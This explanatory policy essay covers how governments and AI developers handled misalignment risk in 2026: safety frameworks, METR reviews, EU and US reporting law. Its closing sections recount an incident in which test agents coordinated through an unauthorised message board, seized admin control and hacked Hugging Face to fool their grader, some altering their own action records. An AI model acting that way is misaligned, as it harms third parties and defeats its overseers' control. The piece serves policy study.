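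In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each area reported to its head of safety.

OpenAI argues for placing safety work inside its research organisation. The argument has some merit, because people who train a model can correct a fault earlier than a separate team that sees the finished product. OpenAI has also kept publishing alignment research, including work on models that reason about their graders. But outsiders find it harder to tell how much safety work a company does when that work has no team or budget of its own.

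### Misalignment in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version sorted them into two groups, one of which, the "tracked" categories, covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI committed to testing models against set thresholds in these areas and to having adequate safeguards before releasing a model that crossed one.

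OpenAI put most of the capabilities closest to misalignment into "research" categories instead. These included a model's ability to work for long periods without supervision, deliberately underperform on tests, copy itself without permission and undermine safeguards. OpenAI planned to study these threats and develop better tests for them, but it set no threshold that would hold back a release. Misalignment could still matter once a model had crossed a threshold in a tracked category, because the framework also discussed safeguards against a misaligned model.

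OpenAI's criteria help explain the split. The company tracked a risk only if it was plausible, severe and measurable, and it judged that the research categories did not yet meet these criteria. Opponents of regulation apply a similar standard to the state and also conclude that misalignment isn't ready for firm duties. Developers also lack a test for misalignment, so leaving the problem to them doesn't supply one.

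In its reply to the Financial Times in August 2026, the company named research leaders for the same three tracked areas and mentioned none of the research categories. This suggests its priorities had changed little, although a press statement is weaker evidence than the policy itself.

A company can also revise its own policy. The April 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change, but one developer's low standards could still spread to another under this clause.

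### How Anthropic assessed itself

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a much longer self-assessment. Its case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have concealed strong capabilities. It also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes. In one section, Claude, the company's own AI, reviews the assessment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in a safety filter that the company had missed for eleven months. Anthropic would probably have left that out if it only wanted to reassure people.

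Outsiders have looked especially closely at the section on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. This matters for misalignment because faster progress leaves less time to understand one model before the next arrives. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is crossed only if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

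The public version of the August report put the acceleration below that level, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

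METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic's policy depends on which side of the threshold the company places itself, and the public could not see how close it was.

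METR published its own estimate the same day. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, but the redactions mean the public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

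On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The announcement can't be credited entirely to METR's review, because an earlier filing had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both statements appeared in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company had a strong legal reason to be candid.

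### Outside review by invitation

Outside criticism has improved some of this work. In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR (2026) expected the company to include them in the public version.

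The terms of review have improved too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report's case on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything in that review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they had access only to the company's internal report. For the November assessment, METR received extensive private data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information. METR could also disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them.

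METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. OpenAI later widened monitoring of its own agents after outside reviewers reported gaps.

This supports the view that companies can respond to evidence without a law requiring them to, but it also shows how much they benefit from scrutiny they could have refused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

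### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Reviewers also rely on a company's staff to explain the material under review. So when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, the dismissals worried people outside the company as well as the researchers' colleagues.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

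The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which he describes as part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers fear that the company's statements about them will discourage others from speaking freely.

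Balesni's subject was already sensitive. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked what OpenAI had done to assess how technical changes to its Astra model would affect oversight of AI agents' reasoning, and noted that the company had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor. This shows that monitoring could conflict with how OpenAI wanted to build its models, though it does not show why Balesni lost his job.

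The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) said that nobody outside yet knew exactly what the researchers had shared. Bloomberg had reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such information, which could help an attacker or a competitor. But OpenAI carried out the investigation itself and gave the public few details by which to judge it.

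OpenAI had earlier disputes of this kind. The Decoder reported that the company dismissed two members of its Superalignment team in 2024 over alleged leaks. That August a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The 2024 staff letter had argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

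The law gives limited protection to employees who report misalignment. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote on X that California protects whistleblowers who raise concerns with the government, law enforcement or their own company. It does not generally protect those who go to the press or a private organisation such as METR, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't. An employee with evidence of misalignment would therefore be safer taking it to a public agency, but that helps only if the agency has the power to act on the evidence and staff who understand it.

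## The reply that some binding rules should come before the science is settled

The public mostly learns about misalignment when a company chooses to publish something or an employee takes the risk of speaking out. People who favour early regulation see this as the main problem with waiting for the science, because the companies that would have to obey the rules control much of the evidence lawmakers are waiting for. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that governments should therefore begin with rules that produce evidence.

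They accept part of the readiness argument, writing that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. If nobody knows how often models deceive their operators, a ban on deceptive models might miss its target, but a duty to look for deception and record the results would help people find out.

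### Why the existing evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that lawmakers who rely on the evidence already available will overlook some risks, because that evidence is biased by what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the faults but never published a report on the decisions that had led to them.

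Researchers also learn most about whatever is easiest to measure. They can easily spot when a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but it may still associate that group with worse jobs or worse character. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights, which encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings, before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

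The paper's last concern is who does the research. AI companies write many of the field's papers, and most computer science professors in one study had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. The paper adds that five of the seventeen academics who called for a high standard of evidence in 2024 had business ties that their article did not list. The omission was serious, but it doesn't refute their argument, and they also favoured transparency rules that many companies would rather avoid.

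For misalignment, selective disclosure and the lack of precedent matter most. Published evidence can also exaggerate the danger, since researchers whose grants depend on AI being dangerous have a reason to leave out experiments that found nothing alarming. Either way, lawmakers would do better with complete records than with what people choose to publish.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for regulation. One is a public institute that studies risks and evaluates systems. Nine others would require documentation from developers. A developer would register its advanced models, describe how it intends them to behave, assess their risks and have an outsider assess them too. It would also document its plans for reducing risk, its monitoring after release, its security, its use of computing power and its procedures for shutting a model down.

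One objective would give regulators those documents in full and the public redacted versions, and another would let courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors'. The remaining three are incident reports, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers.

None of this requires a regulator to decide whether a model is aligned. Investigators could also use the description of intended behaviour as a dated record to compare with what the model did.

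By the paper's count, the EU fully met nine of the objectives in February 2025, while the United States met only the one about a public institute. None of the seven jurisdictions it covered had given courts the power to compare documents.

### What documents do to a company's incentives

That power matters because lawsuits can otherwise discourage people from writing things down. In many legal systems, someone who sues a company can demand its internal documents. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a dangerous design therefore creates evidence that a future opponent could use, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about this. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal decision, as a case in which Ford's internal communications about a risk helped the plaintiffs win.

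A duty to document gives each AI developer a reason to be at least as careful as its rivals. If a developer has to assess whether its agents evade monitoring, a missing assessment is itself a breach, and a thin one looks bad in court beside a competitor's thorough one. The paper expresses the hope that this pressure would steadily raise standards.

Developers might object to the burden. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is far less of a burden than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for large companies, though a small newcomer would find the same paperwork harder. Public commitments may still need a law to make them enforceable, as OpenAI's unkept promise of computing power for its Superalignment team suggests.

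Another objection is that modest reporting duties would gradually lead to heavy regulation. The paper replies that legislators would still have to pass any stricter rules, and that if the evidence persuades them to, democracy is working as it should. That is a sound answer for citizens, but it won't reassure companies, which may still prefer not to discover anything that could justify a ban.

### Whether reporting duties discourage the search

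This is the most troublesome objection, and a simple model shows why. A search for hidden misalignment costs a developer *c* and finds a fault with probability *q*. Correcting the fault saves the developer *B*, mainly by preventing accidents. If the developer must report the fault, bad publicity and a delayed release cost it *R*. The developer therefore gains from searching if *qB* > *c* when it has no duty to report, but only if *q*(*B* − *R*) > *c* when it does.

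Suppose, using invented figures, that a search costs $3 million and has a 10% chance of finding a fault. Correcting the fault saves $50 million, and reporting it costs $40 million. Without the duty to report, the expected gain from searching is $5 million, which is more than the search costs, so the company searches. The duty cuts that gain to $1 million, which is less than the search costs, so the company doesn't search, and it breaks no law because it has nothing to report.

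A lawmaker can restore the incentive by fining inadequate searches. If the fine is *F* and inspectors catch a fraction *s* of the companies that deserve it, searching pays when *q*(*B* − *R*) + *sF* > *c*. With a $20 million fine, inspectors would have to catch more than one offender in ten. They would also need to recognise an inadequate search, which takes expertise but is easier than judging whether a model is aligned.

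When the duty to report risks is stronger than the duty to look for them, little testing can result, as happened under American chemical law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a manufacturer that learned of a substantial risk had to tell the government, but it generally didn't have to test its chemicals. Over the next three decades, regulators required tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when they began their reviews. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots have a reason to come forward, because those who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty.

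The evidence from AI is thin. The EU's reporting duties began to apply in August 2025, and they have not stopped developers from publishing unflattering results, such as Google's account of the training penalty that made its model less open about shortcuts. But nobody can count the searches for problems that companies decided against on legal advice, and the EU has been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

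The objection is therefore a strong one against a law that requires only reports, but much weaker against the full list in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which includes internal and outside risk assessments. Lawmakers could also copy the pilots' scheme and treat a prompt report more leniently than a late one.

### Europe's duties on loss of control

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities. A European Commission press release quoted in ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* gives loss of control over a model as an example.

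*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into ten detailed commitments on safety and security. The code is voluntary. A developer can sign it or comply with the Act another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applied to it. Even for developers who sign, following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

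The code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must consider, along with weapons such as biological ones, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For loss of control, the main steps are as follows:

1. The developer writes scenarios in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The code lists misalignment as a possible cause.
2. It tests the model, including with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour, and tries to minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers. Outside evaluators must usually test it too.
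3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A verbal rating such as "moderate" is acceptable.
4. It compares the result with limits that it has set for itself, allowing a margin for error.
5. It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

There is no good test for misalignment, and the code partly avoids the need for one. The developer must define its limits by what a model can do, such as evade oversight or copy itself, and may also include what the model tends to do. Capabilities are easier to measure than aims, although a model can hide its capabilities too by underperforming on purpose. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, so its drafters evidently did not think poor data excused a company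 from acting.

Before release, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. Under the code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. The report must also describe the limits of the developer's safeguards. One example in the code is that training on bad behaviour can make it harder to detect later, the same problem Anthropic's researchers met with their honeypots. The AI Office may also need to know if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

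The code also makes named people responsible. Whoever monitors the risks must not also run research or product development, and companies should not retaliate against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) found that the division of these roles most needed clarification and set out how companies should handle it. Signatories must also report serious incidents, and the code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". That may make companies less nervous about reporting, but it does not promise them immunity.

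Most of this is process regulation. The fifth step is a substantive rule, because it can stop a release, but the developer chooses the limit and judges whether the model has crossed it. A company that sets a generous limit could follow every step and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office can question that judgement, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how well the Office does this.

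### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

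Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so worried employees have an alternative to going to the press.

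By October the office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the office had judged the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under a voluntary system, the companies could have decided for themselves when they had answered enough.

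Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree. If the Act doesn't cover such cases, Europe's rules could miss some of the most informative failures, because a new model can misbehave in its developer's laboratory before its release.

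Staffing is another weakness. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. They assumed that the rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing-power threshold. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

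So far the office has used its power to ask questions, and there is no public record of a fine or a withdrawn model. Four months is too short to call that a failure. The early record shows that a regulator can demand evidence about misalignment before scientists agree on how to measure it, but it does not yet show that the evidence will change what a company does.

### Rules that demand what nobody can yet do

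Some advocates of regulation would go beyond collecting evidence and adopt technology-forcing rules. Such a rule sets a target that industry can't yet meet and a deadline, so companies have to invent a way to meet it. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and about 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. When it passed, no carmaker had a production car that met these standards. Companies faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car they sold in breach of them, which was more than most new cars cost.

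The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year extension. Carmakers asked for one in 1972, the agency refused, and they sued. In February 1973 the judges sent the decision back to the agency, partly because they thought wrongly refusing a delay could do more harm than wrongly granting one. The EPA then gave the companies another year but set interim standards, which were stricter in California.

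Even the interim standards were strict enough that carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars in the 1975 model year. A converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the metals, so the EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. The law limited emissions without requiring a particular device, so Honda could meet the original 1975 standards with a redesigned engine and no converter.

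Further delays followed, some because of the energy crisis and one because the agency worried that converters gave off sulphuric acid. The full standard for unburned fuel took effect in 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide target, and the original target did not take effect until the 1990s. The law missed its deadlines by years, but it produced a technology that carmakers had been in little hurry to adopt.

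Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the car industry to argue that safety rules need not cripple AI developers. He notes that environmental standards did not destroy the industry, and cites a review that found such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This reasonably answers the fear that any regulation will hand the lead to a rival country, but it does not show that a government could force companies to solve alignment.

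### Where the comparison with exhaust breaks down

In 1970 a laboratory could collect a car's exhaust in a bag and calculate the grams of each pollutant per mile. A law requiring 90% less misalignment would need a comparable unit. The share of honeypot tests that a model fails is inadequate, because Anthropic's training on similar cases would have exceeded a 90% reduction target without making the model much safer.

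Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this kind of result "performative compliance", meaning that the system has learned only to look obedient to the law under evaluation. Volkswagen also cheated on emissions tests, but university researchers exposed the deception by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Alignment researchers have no equally dependable way to check how a system behaves outside evaluations.

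Engineers in 1970 also had a good idea of which technology to develop. Catalysts that cleaned exhaust already existed, but engineers had to make them cheap and durable enough for millions of cars. Alignment researchers have many methods but don't yet know which, if any, will work on much more capable systems. When carmakers missed a deadline, Congress could postpone it and accept more years of smog. If AI developers missed a deadline, a government would have to choose between halting their products and accepting a danger of unknown size.

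Technology-forcing rules suit AI control better than alignment. Staged violations can show what share a company's monitoring system catches and how fast staff stop an agent. A law could require these figures to improve each year while leaving the method to the developer. Staged violations may be easier to catch than real ones, but the figures measure the company's safeguards rather than a model that might hide its aims.

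The EU's code is less ambitious. It generally requires developers to use methods that are at least "state of the art", so the standard rises when researchers find better ones. Companies have to keep up with the research, but the code doesn't require anyone to advance it.

### Which duties survive the readiness argument

| Duty | Does it depend on measuring a model's aims? | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|
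| Register models, record their intended behaviour and keep logs | No | Yes |
| Search for misalignment, admit outside evaluators and report the results | Only imperfectly | Yes, if inspectors can tell a serious search from a token one |
| Run powerful agents only with working monitoring and a tested way to stop them | No | Yes |
| Hold back a model that exceeds the developer's own risk limit | Partly | Yes, but it is weak unless a regulator can challenge the limit |
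| Reduce misalignment by a fixed percentage by a set date | Yes | No |
| Release only models that have passed an alignment test | Yes | No |

The monitoring duty is a substantive rule, but it withstands the readiness argument because an inspector can check compliance without knowing the model's aims. The distinction between process and substantive rules is therefore only a rough guide to what a government can require today. A rule is vulnerable to the readiness argument to the extent that enforcing it requires measuring a model's aims.

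Lawmakers can therefore do more than require documentation or wait for the science, but they have no reliable way to keep misaligned models off the market. To block releases now, they would have to either accept sometimes blocking safe models or specify in advance which findings would justify blocking a release.

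## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the duty to report it

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. No law clearly required the company to act on such evidence of misalignment or tell anyone about it.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, point out that nearly everything the public knows about the break-in comes from a few documents. The main ones are OpenAI's technical report, a timeline from Hugging Face, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research. METR did not examine how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings, so the public has only the company's account of what they knew and decided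 in May and June.

### The warnings

OpenAI's agents could download software from a shared internal store. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board, which OpenAI hadn't intended.

By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody shut the work down. No law clearly required the team to tell anyone outside OpenAI, because reporting laws mostly cover harm, and OpenAI did not yet know of any harm the agents had done.

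On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Their decision is easier to understand because suspicious network activity might look normal in a hacking test, but the responders also knew that the agents were communicating in a way nobody had authorised.

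The store crashed late on 4 July. Responders took it offline the next day after discovering that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and, on 6 July, told the store's supplier, JFrog, about the flaw. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point and did not see the significance of the agents' communications. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier, but the evidence had not reached everyone who needed it to decide whether to restart the tests.

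JFrog heard about its flaw within a day because security researchers have a long-standing custom of telling suppliers about faults the suppliers can fix. OpenAI's staff had no comparable custom to follow in deciding whom to call when agents started secretly cooperating.

### The break-in and its motive

The agents found another way onto the internet on 8 July and set up a new message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nguyen and colleagues link the 1,200 and 70,000 figures to the alert of 27 June, but METR's count starts on 8 July. The staff who let the test continue in June were therefore not seeing activity on that scale, although the staff who restarted the tests in July made it possible.

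On 10 July, an agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts that had been exposed online. Agents entered the company's production systems the next day, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. By then, the agents had run their own commands on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline and gets 17,613 separate actions.

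OpenAI was the only company that could have stopped the test, but it did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but had no control over the agents. No public authority could help, because none had been told about the events of May and June.

METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended. The agents worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task, but they expected the grader to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. Early accounts had suggested instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers to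 the test. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Hundreds of agents broke into another company to get around a check on how they had obtained their proof. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed with the proof they had worked out.

This was reward hacking on a large scale. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task. They joined because they expected the attack to help with cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

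### Disclosure and shutdown

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its role while investigating a separate problem. On 19 July, an alert led its staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The staff then found stolen Hugging Face login details, and the two companies compared findings on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its models were probably responsible, stopped the ExploitGym tests, and announced the incident publicly on 21 July.

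Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work using the family of research models that had led the attack. It halted training of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version still running, 64 days after the first warning on 26 May.

OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though METR did not check that estimate. Even if the estimate is right, the alert of 27 June shows that a warning helps only if the person who receives it stops the work.

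Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported. Google confirmed its own case in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta said that one of its models had hacked real systems before release. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May.

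### The American reporting laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. New York's duties don't begin until January 2027, so California's law was more pressing for OpenAI in July.

Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law and AI, 2026) that the definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused nothing close to this level of harm.

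The fourth category doesn't require harm, but an incident must meet all three of its conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear whether this incident did. METR's August report added evidence on the first condition.

| Condition | Reasons to think the break-in met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions, and METR found that some altered the records of their own actions | The agents may simply have used every available means, and they wanted to fool an automated grader, not people |
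| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking in a sealed environment, not attacks on a real company | The test did ask the agents to hack, with some safeguards switched off |
| It demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered | The damage was limited and nobody was hurt, so the link to mass casualties is remote |

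Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. A prosecutor could point out that California's law names a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way an AI model could cause a catastrophe, but would still have to show that this attack made harm on that scale materially more likely.

The first condition, which requires a report only if a model was deceptive, has a different problem in that it depends on facts that may not emerge until somebody has investigated. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset had shown a clear interest in tampering with their records and that about 7% had tampered with them in small ways. Outsiders learned this only because OpenAI had invited METR in. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require such information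 in advance, because reporting is supposed to produce it.

For the same reason, the readiness argument has some force against these statutes, even though they impose only process rules. Whether a model was deceptive depends partly on its aims. If lawmakers had instead listed events such as unauthorised access, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

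Even a compulsory report might not have revealed much. Arnold and Llerena say the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They list questions that such a summary would leave open, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI answered both in its August report, but no American AI law required it to.

They recommend that companies report unexpected behaviour and serious safety failures before anyone is hurt, even when the model isn't available to the public. An agency could revise the list of reportable events and investigate. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details once it had dealt with the emergency. They also want states to share what they learn with federal officials, which some state laws restrict. Developers would have less discretion, but regulators would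 need enough staff to read more reports, many of them about minor faults.

### What European law required

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the Act's definition, which covers four kinds of harm:

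- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Of these, harm to property seems to best fit a break-in at a software company, but DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required a report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but warn that it may not cover future incidents. OpenAI's main research model was never meant for release, which makes the Act's reach less certain. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a version of one that OpenAI sells, so the company would have found it harder to argue that the whole episode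 fell outside the Act.

The EU's voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, calls for a first report within five days of a company learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. This avoids most of the difficulty with the American definition, because the company doesn't have to decide whether the model was deceptive.

On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the AI Office about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. European officials therefore knew about the break-in by 21 July at the latest, within about a day of OpenAI making the connection.

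By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. A vague threshold gives a company room to report one incident and not another, and makes it hard for the AI Office to prove that the company broke the law.

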